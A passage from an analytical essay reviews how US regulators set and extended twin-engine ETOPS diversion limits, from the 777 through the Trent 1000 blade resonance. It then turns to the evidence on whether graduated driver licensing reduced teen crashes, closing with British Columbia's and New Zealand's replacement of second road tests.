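The FAA reasoned from experience with earlier aircraft. It had found that new aircraft were unreliable mostly because of design or manufacturing faults, which thorough testing can find, and seldom because of random breakages. Aircraft that had few problems during certification tended to have few afterwards. On the aircraft the FAA had assessed for ETOPS, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles.

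The 99% figure probably makes the test look better than it is. An engine that makes two flights a day needs about four years to reach 3,000 cycles, and ETOPS was only nine years old, so problems that develop slowly had had little time to appear. Testing a single engine is also a poor way to find a fault that affects only some engines. If one engine in 100 has a manufacturing defect, the test engine probably won't have it.

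The FAA's main example was the Airbus A320. Four months after it entered service, its engine shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the threshold of 0.02, and the rate took 16 months to fall below the threshold. Yet only two engines had shut down in the first two years. The early rate was high because the fleet had flown so little: one shutdown in about 7,000 engine-hours is enough to produce it. Even engines that exactly met the threshold would have a one-in-eight chance of at least one shutdown in that time. The FAA concluded that the A320 had been reliable from the start.

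That is a fair reading of the numbers, but the A320's engine belonged to an established family. A commenter had argued that only products closely related to earlier ones had been this reliable on entering service. The FAA replied that every jet engine since the first derives from earlier designs. That is true, but it doesn't answer the commenter, because some engines differ from their predecessors much more than others do.

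### The European authorities' 120 minutes

The Joint Aviation Authorities, which coordinated European regulators' rules, did distinguish between old and new engine designs. They offered 120-minute approval when the 777 entered service. Before granting 180 minutes, they wanted 20,000 engine-hours in service with the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines, and 50,000 with General Electric's GE90, which was not derived from an existing engine.

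Neither 50,000 nor 20,000 engine-hours is enough to confirm that an engine type meets the 180-minute threshold of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The upper bound on the rate is 0.06 after 50,000 hours without a shutdown, and 0.15 after 20,000. But a record of this length can reveal an unreliable engine. An engine type with a true rate of 0.14 would have about one chance in 1,000 of completing 50,000 hours without a shutdown, and one in 16 of completing 20,000.

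The 120-minute limit alone would have done little to protect passengers from a bad engine while flight hours accumulated. The shutdown rate affects the calculated risk much more than the diversion time does. At a shutdown rate of 0.14, the risk of a double shutdown would be 94 in 100 million eight-hour flights with a 180-minute limit and 63 in 100 million with a 120-minute limit. A twin that only just met the FAA's 120-minute standard had a risk of 8 in 100 million. A better argument for starting at 120 minutes is that a new aircraft may have faults outside its engines, such as an electrical failure or a fire, and an extra hour of diversion makes those considerably worse.

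In practice the two policies differed little. The FAA granted 180 minutes in May 1995, but when United began ETOPS flights in June, it kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to satisfy its pilots. Norris reported that British Airways had decided not to use its 777s on ETOPS routes at first.

### Commercial motives on both sides

In April 1991 Bob Reich, a United first officer who followed the subject for the Air Line Pilots Association, told the Seattle Times that early ETOPS was "a pure marketing ploy". Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who chaired an airline passengers' association, said that no amount of testing could replace daily use. Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot, asked why anyone would fly a new aircraft to its limits while the paint was still wet.

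About two weeks later the same newspaper printed a piece by Robert W. Reich of the pilots' union, evidently the same man. He now wrote that Boeing was attempting something very difficult and might fail, but that trying would make certification more thorough and the 777 a much better aircraft. The figures DeSantis collected support him. FAA staff spent 120,000 hours on the 777, about three times as many as on any other aircraft. Early ETOPS added nine months to certification, and the test aircraft flew roughly twice as much as those for the 757 or 767.

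Livingston was right about the statistics, but he did not mention that under the old method, passengers were on board when an aircraft's early faults appeared, because it built up its 250,000 engine-hours in passenger service. For the 777, Boeing and the engine makers had to look for those faults before the aircraft carried passengers. Livingston's objection still applied to the faults they missed, since a fault that appears three hours from an airport is more dangerous than one that appears 30 minutes away.

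Airbus opposed early ETOPS too. As early as 1988, a trade journal reported that Airbus feared one or two dramatic incidents on 180-minute flights would turn the press and public against ETOPS altogether. According to DeSantis, Airbus wanted to protect sales of the A340, which was exempt from the rules because it had four engines. DeSantis also considers Airbus unlucky that its own A320 gave the FAA such a useful precedent. Boeing's motive was just as commercial, and neither company's motive is evidence of how often a 777's engines would stop.

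### The 777 in service

By January 2000, more than 200 777s were in service and had flown over two million engine-hours. According to the FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000), their latest shutdown rate was 0.007 per 1,000 engine-hours, about a third of the limit. If the rate had been the same throughout, there would have been 14 shutdowns, and the upper bound on the rate would be 0.011. The FAA's prediction had come true, at least by the fifth year. However, the figure does not measure the rate in the first months, when critics expected trouble, and success with one aircraft type does not establish that the method would work for every other.

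In March 2003, a United 777 flew for 177 minutes on one engine, close to the full 180 minutes. Flight 842 was flying from Auckland to Los Angeles when the crew received warnings of low oil and then high oil temperature in one engine. They throttled it back to idle, but the temperature kept rising, so they shut it down. A bearing had failed. The nearest airport was Honolulu, three hours away, but after checking the weather there, the crew chose Kona, also in Hawaii.

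The flight is weak evidence about the engines' reliability. At 0.007 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of the other engine stopping in 177 minutes is about 1 in 50,000, and even an engine that failed a hundred times as often would have reached Kona 499 times in 500. The flight is more relevant to Lynn Helms's question from 1983, whether a single engine could keep an airliner in the air for hours and also power its systems, which one engine did on this flight.

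A more troubling event came in January 2008, when ice in the fuel system of a British Airways 777 caused both engines to lose power on approach to Heathrow. The aircraft came down short of the runway, but nobody died. DeSantis does not count the accident against ETOPS because it happened during landing, when the aircraft was well within its distance limit. That is technically correct, but a single cause affected both engines, and no shutdown rate would have revealed this risk.

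### The 207-minute extension

In February 1999 the Air Transport Association, which represented American airlines, asked the FAA to extend the limit by 15%, from 180 to 207 minutes. The request is a good test case for regulatory capture because the industry drafted the proposal and the FAA adopted most of it.

The FAA received 44 comments, 12 of them opposed. The Allied Pilots Association, the American Airlines pilots' union, pointed out that only flights between South America and New Zealand were impossible under the existing limit. In the North Pacific, bad weather at diversion airports forced airlines to consider other routes for twins on only a few days a year. The union suspected that the real purpose was to help Boeing sell the 777 in place of older aircraft with three or four engines, and argued that being economically desirable did not make the change necessary. Airbus also saw no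 justification for the change, although in 1996 it had joined Boeing in asking regulators to go beyond 180 minutes.

In reply, the FAA first noted that 32 of the 44 commenters were in favour. This was a poor argument, because those in favour included Boeing, United and Continental, which stood to gain. The FAA then denied that the decision had anything to do with selling aircraft, and gave a safety reason that deserves more attention.

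Before take-off, an airline may rely on a diversion airport only if the forecast there is comfortably better than the minimum for landing. If an airport in Alaska or eastern Russia has a poor forecast, a twin flying from Japan to the United States with a 180-minute limit may have to take a more southerly track, farther from land. With a 207-minute limit, it can stay on the northern track and pass close to the airports with poor forecasts. United had studied more than a year of weather data and found that those airports stayed open to landings when a flight might have needed them, so the longer limit could bring the aircraft nearer to a runway.

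The calculated risk of losing both engines to independent causes was also low. At the 777's rate of 0.007 and a limit of 207 minutes, it was about 0.3 in 100 million eight-hour flights, one-seventh of the risk for a twin that just met the 180-minute standard.

The FAA allowed the extension to 207 minutes only in the North Pacific, only when conditions ruled out a 180-minute flight, and only for airlines that already had 180-minute approval. United expected to use it for 10 to 15% of departures. Before each such flight, the aircraft's satellite communications, fuel gauges, automatic throttle and auxiliary power unit all had to be working.

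Some details support the critics. An industry group that included Boeing had drawn up the equipment requirements, and the 777 was the only aircraft that met them. The airlines had offered to file monthly reports, but the FAA did not require them, though it asked its own local offices for monthly figures. The FAA also declined to wait for agreement with foreign regulators, because it did not want this to delay "reasonable action in response to any request by those it directly regulates".

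Even so, this is not capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The 777's record supported the extra 27 minutes, and the FAA allowed them only in the one region where it had a specific safety argument. The pilots were probably right that the airlines' reasons were economic. That did not oblige the FAA to refuse, but it was a good reason to want a weather study from someone other than United.

### The end of the fixed ceiling

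The FAA had treated 207 minutes as a stopgap, and in June 2000 it asked an advisory committee to write standards for longer flights. The committee's working group of more than 50 people took two years to draft them. The FAA published the draft almost unchanged as its 2003 proposal, and the final rule took effect in February 2007.

Twin-engine aircraft no longer had a fixed limit on diversion time. A manufacturer could now seek approval for as long a diversion as the aircraft's systems could support, with fire suppression a main constraint, and the FAA would set each airline's limit by region. Over the North Atlantic, 180 minutes was enough. Flights between the American west coast and Australia or New Zealand could go beyond 240 minutes. In 2011 Air New Zealand became the first airline to use a 240-minute limit, under New Zealand's version of the rule, and gained a slightly more direct route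 from Los Angeles to Auckland. The FAA also made early ETOPS a permanent option, so a manufacturer could offer a service record, extra analysis and testing, or both.

At the same time, the FAA applied ETOPS to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport. Their operators objected that such rules were too expensive and that 35 years of safe flying had shown them to be unnecessary. The FAA answered that fires, medical emergencies and losses of cabin pressure do not depend on the number of engines. Boeing had counted 73 losses of pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000, 33 of them on aircraft with more than two engines. But the FAA conceded on cost, exempting these aircraft from the ETOPS maintenance programme and exempting their cargo flights from nearly all of the rule.

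Boeing, which had staked its long-range business on the 777, thus gained longer routes, while the four-engine A340 became subject to new requirements. Although this outcome could raise suspicion of regulatory capture, the FAA's reasoning was consistent with its position since 1985 that failures of other systems could matter more than engine failures.

### The Trent 1000 reversal

By 2018 the FAA allowed Boeing's 787, a newer twin, to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. On 17 April that year it cut the limit to 140 minutes for 787s with the Package C version of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engine. These engines powered about a quarter of all 787s, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018).

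The fault was a resonance in the Trent 1000's intermediate-pressure compressor. A compressor blade has natural frequencies, and if something pushes it repeatedly at one of them, the vibration builds up, much as a swing goes higher when someone pushes it in time. The airflow did this to one row of blades at high thrust and at certain temperatures and altitudes. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explained that the vibration caused fatigue damage, which could accumulate until a blade broke and the engine stopped.

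This made the failure of one engine a threat to the other. When an engine stops in cruise, the crew normally sets the remaining one to maximum continuous thrust. On a long diversion it may run that way for hours, which could keep its blades in resonance and make any that were already cracked break sooner.

The usual risk calculation does not account for any of this. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the standard for limits beyond 180 minutes, it gives a risk of 0.9 in 100 million eight-hour flights for a 330-minute diversion. If the strain made the second engine 100 times as likely to stop, the risk would be 88 in 100 million. The multiplier of 100 is only an illustration, because the FAA described the increase as significant without giving a figure. Compared with a 330-minute diversion, a 140-minute one reduces the time at high thrust by a factor of 2.4, and the risk probably falls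 by more because fatigue damage accumulates.

This point had come up in 1994, when a commenter on the 777's conditions wanted the engine-monitoring programme to allow for 200 minutes at maximum continuous thrust. The FAA answered that engine certification already showed that this thrust would be available for "any conceivable diversion time". The FAA also required a vibration test of the 777's engines to rule out damaging resonances. The Trent 1000 was a different engine on a later aircraft, but it is a clear exception to the FAA's general claim. It also shows a limit of testing by cycles, because an engine on the ground can run thousands of cycles without reaching the combination of thrust, temperature and altitude that causes the damage.

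The FAA cut the distance limit because of an engineering finding, without citing a shutdown rate. For about a year it had known of several engine failures and many cracked blades, and airlines had been removing damaged engines after inspections. It cut the limit only after Rolls-Royce had identified the resonance and Boeing had passed the finding on. It then skipped prior public comment and gave operators three days to comply. Counting shutdowns would have been a slow way to learn that the two engines were no longer independent. The drawback is that the FAA depended on the faulty part's manufacturer to investigate it and report honestly.

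Two days after the order, the FAA let aircraft with new or refurbished blades in both engines keep their full limit until the engines had made 300 flights. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018) put the affected fleet at about 262 aircraft worldwide, flown by 21 operators. Only 14 of the aircraft were registered in the United States. The FAA estimated that compliance would cost $85 per aircraft, for an hour's work on the flight manual. The estimate excluded the disruption to airlines' schedules, for which Rolls-Royce later apologised.

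In January 2019 the FAA limited ETOPS for 787-8s with an older version of the engine, Package B. According to its notice in the Federal Register, the same resonance was less severe in these engines but still unsafe. No American operator had an affected aircraft at the time, so the limit was preventive.

Rolls-Royce had meanwhile redesigned the Package C blades. It put the first ones on a test engine in June 2018 and had approval by the end of the year. In 2019 the FAA raised the limit for Package C from 140 to 180 minutes, and aircraft with the new blades could return to 330, as Rolls-Royce announced in *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*. Airlines regained the 330-minute limit by fitting a part, without first building up a new service record. Early ETOPS had worked on the same principle, that a proven remedy for a known fault can substitute for years of operation. The principle is reasonable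 only when engineers understand the fault well, as they did here.

A more recent dispute is over the airports that the limits depend on. In 2026 Qantas joined ZIPAIR and WestJet in an appeal to the FAA over the use of Midway, an atoll in the North Pacific, for ETOPS flights, according to ch-aviation's *Qantas joins carriers backing Midway ETOPS ahead of ULR ops*. Airbus and the Allied Pilots Association had warned in 1999 that a longer limit might make some diversion airports redundant and lead to their closure. The FAA did not expect that to happen in the North Pacific, but it agreed that keeping such airports open was an international problem that needed a long-term solution. If an airline loses a diversion airport, its twins may have to fly a longer route even if their limit in minutes stays the same.

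## Graduated driver licensing and what it achieved

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) loosens restrictions on new drivers in stages. They first drive with an adult in the car, then alone but not on the riskiest kinds of trip, and finally without special limits. Florida introduced the first American scheme in 1996, and by 2012 every state had some form of GDL.

Crashes killed 2,899 teenagers in the United States in 2024, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Per mile driven, drivers aged 16 to 19 have about three times as many fatal crashes as drivers aged 20 and over. This is partly due to youth and partly to inexperience, which affects new drivers of every age. Kinnear and Wallbank (2020), in *Graduated driver licensing in the Isle of Man*, cite estimates that most learning takes place in the first 1,000 to 3,000 miles of driving alone. Novices therefore have to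 drive alone to become safe, even though doing so puts them at risk. A report from the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, calls this dilemma the "young driver problem". Graduated driver licensing (GDL) is an attempt to move those early miles into safer conditions. The risk is higher at night and rises with each passenger of a similar age, so most schemes limit both.

| Stage | What the driver may do | What usually ends it |
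| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner's permit | Drive with a licensed adult in the car | 3 to 12 months' wait, often some hours of practice, and a road test |
| Intermediate licence | Drive alone, but not late at night or with several young passengers | A set period or a birthday |
| Full licence | Drive at any hour with anyone | |

GDL thus removes the human check, the adult in the car, before it lifts the restrictions.

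### One learner in Ohio

*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules that applied to a teenager who got her learner's permit in Ohio on her 16th birthday in 2018. She needed 24 hours of lessons in a classroom or online, 8 hours at the wheel with a driving school, and 50 hours of practice, 10 of them at night. She also had to hold the permit for six months, so she could not take the road test until she was sixteen and a half.

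The test had two parts. In one, the learner steered around markers. In the other, she drove while an examiner noted errors in turning, stopping, signalling, choosing lanes and keeping her distance. She failed if her error score was 26 or more on either part. Once she passed, she could drive alone within the usual limits on night driving and passengers, which ended by her 18th birthday at the latest.

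Someone who waited until 18 could skip the lessons, driving school, practice hours and six-month waiting period, and go straight to the road test.

### Time served and measured performance

Ohio assessed this learner's driving once, at the road test, and after that her progress depended on the passage of time. Most laws work this way. The US National Institutes of Health news release *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) lists seven elements, none of which depends on how well the teenager drives, and reports that the most effective laws had at least five. Three are minimum ages of 16 for a permit, 17 for a provisional licence and 18 for a full one. The others are six months with a permit, 50 to 100 hours of supervised driving, a night limit and a passenger limit.

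A suspended licence still postpones unrestricted driving, and in California penalties for offences come sooner for teenagers than for adults (California DMV, 2020). So GDL can set young drivers back for bad conduct, but to advance they need to do little more than stay out of trouble while time passes.

A year without a crash is weak evidence that a teenage driver is safe. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) found that 14% of Californians licensed at 16 under GDL had a reported crash in their first year. Suppose half of these drivers were careful, with a 7% chance of crashing each year, and half were reckless, with a 21% chance. Among those who got through the first year without a crash, 46% would still be reckless, and the group's chance of crashing in the next year would be 13.4%, barely below the original 14%. A state that lifted restrictions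 after one crash-free year would lift them for 86% of these drivers, including most of the reckless ones.

A clean record from the supervised stage is even weaker evidence that someone will drive safely alone. Ohio's applicants held a permit for 200 days on average, and only 1.2% had a police-recorded crash before getting a licence. In their first two months of driving alone, the new drivers had about 30 crashes per 1,000 people, a monthly rate roughly eight times that under supervision. Learners probably drive less, which would explain some of the difference, but having an adult beside them also explains some of it.

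Walshe and colleagues found that each road test a driver failed before passing was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months with a licence, after allowing for age, neighbourhood income and time with a permit. Each extra month with a permit was associated with 2% fewer crashes. Test performance and time with a permit both help predict crashes, but neither predicts much about an individual driver. To assess drivers continuously, a state would need to record events far more common than crashes, much as aviation regulators count engine shutdowns.

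### How much the laws reduced fatal crashes

Most evaluations compare whole populations of teenagers, which avoids relying on individual records that contain little data. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (2010) used ratings of each state's law as good, fair, marginal or poor, based on a system developed by the IIHS. The researchers counted drivers in fatal crashes in each quarter from 1996 to 2007 and used the rate for drivers aged 30 to 59 to adjust for changes unrelated to GDL. The fatal crash rate at ages 15 to 17 was 30% lower under laws rated good, and 11% lower under laws rated fair, than under laws rated poor.

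The researchers also looked at the parts of the laws separately. Fatal crash rates were lower where teenagers had to wait longer for a permit or a licence, where limits on night driving were stricter, and where a new driver could carry no more than one teenage passenger. After the researchers accounted for later licensing, neither a longer permit period nor more hours of required practice made a measurable difference. They measured the hours of practice the laws required, which may differ from the hours learners drove.

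James Fell and colleagues estimated the effects of GDL laws and their two main restrictions by comparing 16- and 17-year-olds with drivers aged 21 to 25 as states adopted the laws between 1990 and 2007. The laws as a whole reduced the younger group's fatal crash rate by 8 to 14%. Night limits reduced fatal crashes at night by 10%, and passenger limits reduced fatal crashes with teenage passengers by 9%. The last two percentages apply only to the crashes that each limit covers. If a third of young drivers' fatal crashes happened at night, a 10% reduction in those crashes would remove about 3% of the total.

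The number of crashes a night limit can prevent depends heavily on its hours. Fell's group found midnight curfews the most effective, but many young drivers crash earlier in the evening. Kinnear and Wallbank counted collisions involving drivers aged 16 to 24 on the Isle of Man over six years. A ban from midnight to 5 a.m. could have prevented at most 73 of them, and a ban from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. at most 228. Reaching those totals would require everyone to obey and every driver in the age group to be a novice.

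Many teenagers break the rules of graduated licensing. In a Californian survey cited by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues in *Association of Graduated Driver Licensing With Driver, Non-Driver, and Total Fatalities*, 44% had broken the night limit and 31% the passenger limit. Others complied by driving earlier, driving alone or taking a parent along. In 2007, Massachusetts tried to improve compliance with severe penalties for driving unsupervised at night. The crash rate of its youngest drivers then fell by 18.6%, from 16.24 to 13.22 per 100 licensed drivers (Insurance Journal, 2015). The penalties can't account for the whole fall, because the state had also made driver education compulsory and added other restrictions, and the comparison covers the recession, when young people drove less.

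Restricting teenagers' driving might also cause deaths if they walk, cycle or ride with worse drivers instead. Zhu and colleagues checked this by counting all traffic deaths among 16- and 17-year-olds from 1995 to 2012. Among 16-year-olds, total deaths were 11% lower under GDL, with no clear increase among passengers, pedestrians or cyclists. That is about 966 lives saved (95% interval 326 to 1,601). Among 17-year-olds, GDL made no difference to total deaths.

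### Less driving or better driving

GDL could reduce crashes by leading teenagers to drive less, drive in safer conditions, get their licences later, or learn more before they drive alone. Which of these happens doesn't matter if a state only wants fewer deaths among 16-year-olds. But only learning and, to some extent, growing older would still protect drivers after the restrictions end.

In *The association of graduated driver licensing with miles driven*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2015) measured how much teenagers drove separately from how dangerous each mile was. They combined national travel surveys from three periods between 1995 and 2009 with records of fatal crashes. The table shows the differences between teenagers who were subject to GDL and those who were not.

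| Age | Fatal crashes per person | Miles driven | Fatal crashes per mile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 37% lower | 21% lower | 17% lower |
| 17 | 17% lower | 20% lower | 3% higher |
| 18 | 7% lower | 8% lower | 1% higher |

At 16, about half of the reduction came from less driving and half from fewer crashes per mile. At 17 and 18, there was no sign of a lower crash rate per mile. Even the 17% reduction in crashes per mile at 16 is uncertain, since its 95% interval extends to a 6% increase. A real reduction would not prove that the teenagers had become better drivers, because a mile driven alone at noon is safer than a mile at midnight with three friends in the car, whatever the driver's skill.

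Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, studied the question without data on miles driven. They used police reports from 12 states to compare the numbers of crashes between two teenagers, between two adults, and between a teenager and an adult.

The pattern of crashes indicates whether there are fewer teenagers on the road or safer ones, as a simplified example shows. Suppose teenagers are three times as likely as adults to cause a crash, and drivers meet each other at random. If half as many teenagers drive, crashes between two teenagers fall by three-quarters, and mixed crashes, between a teenager and an adult, fall by half. If just as many teenagers drive but each is half as likely to cause a crash, crashes between two teenagers fall by half. Mixed crashes fall by only 38%, because adults cause some of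 them.

They found fewer teenagers on the road, mainly at night, but no improvement in how they drove. Teenagers who had been through GDL did not drive better in later years either. Their method relies on assumptions about which drivers meet on the road, and the study based on travel surveys does not, but both studies make a lasting gain in skill unlikely.

Foss and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by following about 517,000 new drivers in California and 1.1 million in North Carolina from the day they could drive alone. In North Carolina, the share of drivers licensed at 16 who crashed within six months fell from 14.1% before GDL to 12.3% after it. In California it fell from 8.0% to 7.6%. These reductions are much smaller than the 20 to 40% found in other evaluations because this study left out teenagers who had no licence yet or were still driving with an adult. Keeping teenagers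 in those two groups for longer is one of the main ways GDL works. In California, the benefit for those licensed at 16 or 17 lasted only a year or two.

Starting to drive later may also reduce crashes, but its effect is hard to isolate. In North Carolina before GDL, 22.7% of people licensed at 16 crashed in their first year, compared with 16.7% of those licensed at 20 and 10.1% of those licensed between 25 and 54. People who start late may be more cautious or have no car of their own. Foss and colleagues warn against assuming that a 16-year-old made to wait until 19 would do as well as someone who chose to wait.

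### More fatal crashes at 18

For several years researchers thought that GDL did not increase crashes at older ages. Insurance Journal (2005) reported an IIHS study which concluded that restrictions on 16-year-olds had not simply moved crashes to older teenagers, because crash rates had also fallen by 11% at 17 and by 6% at 18 and 19. But the rate at 18 might have fallen further without GDL, so the decline does not show that GDL had no harmful effect at that age.

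Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall challenged that view in 2011 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. They analysed fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia for every quarter from 1986 to 2007. The figures below come from their abstract, which the State of Connecticut (2011) reproduced on its website. They compare states that limited both night driving and passengers with states that limited neither.

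| Age | Change in fatal crash rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 combined | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

The increase at 18 matters more than its percentage suggests because 18-year-olds have a higher rate of fatal crashes to begin with, at 46.2 per 100,000 people a year compared with 28.2 at 16. The researchers estimated that all GDL programmes since 1996 were associated with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds, according to a press release from the journal, *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011). On those figures, the increase at 18 offset about four-fifths of the reduction at 16.

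Even so, the researchers did not want to abandon GDL. Stronger programmes had a much larger benefit at 16 than weaker ones, and a similar increase at 18. Foss argued from this that stronger programmes were better for teenagers overall, in UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (2011).

There are two main explanations for the increase. Masten and his colleagues suggested that teenagers miss some experience under GDL. They called supervised driving "co-driving" and argued that drivers learn what full responsibility for a car means only by driving alone, which GDL delays by at least six months. The other explanation is that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules, then start driving with no preparation.

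#### Lost experience

The Californian data from Foss and colleagues include drivers licensed at 16 who had gone two years without a crash and were now 18 or 19. Before GDL, 10.0% of these drivers crashed in the following year, compared with 8.9% after it was introduced. This rough comparison suggests that drivers who started with restrictions learned no less in two years than those who started without them.

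However, this comparison gives both groups the same time behind the wheel, so it misses the effect of starting six months late. Under GDL, 5.7% of California drivers who had not yet crashed had a first crash in their fourth half-year of driving alone, and 4.9% did in their fifth. A driver who reached a given age with six months' less experience might therefore have about 17% more crashes, which is close to the 12% increase in the JAMA study. The 17% estimate is probably too high, because drivers also get older between the two periods and the most crash-prone have already left the group. It also covers all crashes, most of them minor. Still, it shows that a later start could plausibly produce an effect of this size even if drivers learn just as well under GDL.

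#### Waiting for 18

Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2014), in *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, surveyed 1,039 young Americans in 2012. Only 54% had got a licence before turning 18. Among the rest, 23% said the difficulty of the rules for younger drivers was an important reason for not getting one sooner, and 21% said the same of the restrictions on their licences. More of them mentioned the cost, having no car, or being able to get around without driving. Of those from households with incomes of at least $100,000 a year, 79% had a licence before 18, compared with 25% of those from households with under $20,000.

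In the survey, only 32% of the 19- and 20-year-olds who had no licence at 18 got one within a year, and those who blamed the GDL rules were no quicker than the others. Anyone who was only waiting for the rules to lapse should have got a licence soon after turning 18, so this is good evidence that waiting was not widespread. But a fifth of late starters is still about a tenth of all young people, and the survey cannot show how many would have waited before GDL existed.

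Foss and colleagues found that people who started driving at 18 after graduated driver licensing (GDL) took effect crashed at similar or lower rates than those who started at 16 or 17, and concluded that GDL had not created a problem at 18. That conclusion is too broad, because having more beginners at 18 can raise the crash rate at that age even if each beginner is as safe as before. In North Carolina under GDL, about one in five people licensed at 18 crashed in their first year. Among drivers licensed at 16 who had gone two years without a crash, about one in nine crashed in the following year.

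The study's own figures suggest that more people may have become drivers at 18 after GDL. The share of new drivers who were 18 rose from 11% to 15% in California and from 7% to 12% in North Carolina. Migration and population growth could explain some of this rise, and Foss and colleagues cite several other studies that generally found no notable increase in licensing at 18.

The increase at 18 is uncertain. Its 95% interval begins at 1%, and the travel-survey study by Zhu and colleagues found a 7% lower rate at 18, with an interval that includes a 12% increase. Of the proposed explanations, a modest loss of solo experience best fits the evidence. Deliberate waiting probably contributes, but given the survey, it is unlikely to be the main cause.

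#### People who start late

People who start driving at 18 have a poor record in some states. Walshe and colleagues followed more than 120,000 new Ohio drivers for a year. Those licensed at 18 had 180 crashes per 1,000 drivers, compared with 158 for those licensed at 17 and 130 for those licensed at 16. Of those licensed at 18, 37.5% had failed their first road test, compared with 21.6% of those licensed at 16. After adjustment for neighbourhood income, test results and time with a permit, the crash rate was still 19% lower for drivers licensed at 16 than for those licensed at 18.

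Ohio's training for under-18s may explain the gap between the groups, but the comparison cannot prove it. Teenagers with attentive parents and a car at home are more likely to start at 16, and neighbourhood income is a crude measure of these advantages. The gap was widest in the first two months and disappeared in the second half of the year, so any benefit was short-lived.

Researchers are still trying to find out why late starters crash more. *Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young Drivers* (2025), from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, describes a national project to study this question and whether extending GDL or training to late starters would help. The project was still in development in June 2025. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* sets out a trial that assigns training to teenagers at random, so that who chooses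 to start early would not skew the results.

### When the restriction ends

A restriction can save lives without teaching drivers anything, because a crash that GDL prevents at 16 is a lasting benefit even if the risk at 18 is unchanged. A low crash rate during the restricted stage therefore doesn't prove that drivers are ready to leave it. To judge that, a state has to follow drivers after the restrictions end and compare them with drivers of the same age who never had them. Any staged scheme needs the same kind of comparison.

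What people practise before a limit ends also matters. A learner with a parent in the car gets no practice at deciding alone, and a driver barred from the road at midnight gets none at driving then. Ohio's 10 hours of supervised night practice addressed the second gap. A scheme can also lift a limit more gradually, for instance by allowing one young passenger before three.

When a GDL scheme ends at a fixed age, new drivers can most easily avoid its restrictions by waiting to start. They gain nothing by waiting if they must complete the same stages at any starting age. Outside the United States, many GDL schemes cover all new drivers, or at least those up to 25. New Jersey is the only US state that applies its full process to people who start at 18 or later. After GDL began there, crash rates at 18 fell by about 10% relative to older drivers' rates, although some 18-year-olds were still under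 restrictions.

Northern Ireland adopted a scheme of this broader kind on 1 October 2026. In 2024, drivers aged 17 to 23 held 8% of its licences and were responsible for 24% of collisions that killed or seriously injured someone, according to Get Driving Test Ready's *Graduated Driver Licensing in Northern Ireland* (2026). Learner car drivers must now wait at least six months before the practical test and complete a training programme with a logbook. New drivers then display an "R" plate for two years, and those under 24 face limits on passengers between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026). The government also removed the 45 mph limit for learners and new drivers, which had prevented learners from practising at higher speeds.

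The rules for learners apply at any age, so nobody can avoid the six-month wait by waiting until they are older. A new driver could avoid the passenger limits by starting at 24, but few people would put off driving for seven years to carry friends at night. People who were already learning can avoid the new rules if they pass by 31 March 2027, as the infrastructure minister explained in 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman's Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026). Some may therefore rush to take the test with less practice than they would otherwise have had. The first learners subject to the six-month wait cannot take the test until April 2027, so evidence about their crashes will not be available for some time.

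## A clean record in place of a second driving test

Most places with graduated licensing give new drivers one road test, before they first drive alone. British Columbia and New Zealand have required a second one before a full licence. British Columbia dropped it for eligible drivers on 19 October 2026, and New Zealand will do so for most drivers on 25 January 2027. Both changes replace the second test with a check of the driver's record from the stage of driving alone under restrictions, called the novice stage in British Columbia and the restricted stage in New Zealand.

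### What counts as clean

| | British Columbia | New Zealand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean period, under 25 | 24 months, or 18 with an approved course | 12 months |
| Clean period, 25 and over | 12 months | 6 months |
| What spoils the record | A conviction for excessive speed or using an electronic device, or any driving ban or suspension | Any offence that carries demerit points |
| Cost of an offence | The period starts again | Six more months, each time |
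| What follows | 12 months with no alcohol or drugs and closer scrutiny of violations | A full licence |

ICBC, the public insurer that also issues British Columbia's driving licences, describes the province's conditions in *Changes to the Graduated Licensing Program*. New Zealand's Ministry of Transport describes that country's conditions in *Improving New Zealand's Graduated Driver Licensing System*.

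An offence can delay a young driver far longer in British Columbia than in New Zealand. For a 20-year-old in British Columbia, a conviction for phone use in the 23rd month starts another 24 months, so the novice stage lasts almost four years. A New Zealander of the same age who gets demerit points in the 11th month waits until the 18th. Neither set of conditions includes crashes, so a crash matters only if it leads to a penalty that counts.

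New Zealand began counting demerit points towards the new rule on 7 May 2026. Points received since then will not delay anyone who gets a full licence before 25 January, according to 1News' *Drivers on notice as major change to restricted licences kicks in* (2026). A driver with points therefore has a good reason to take the old test while it is available.

### Cost, access and waiting times

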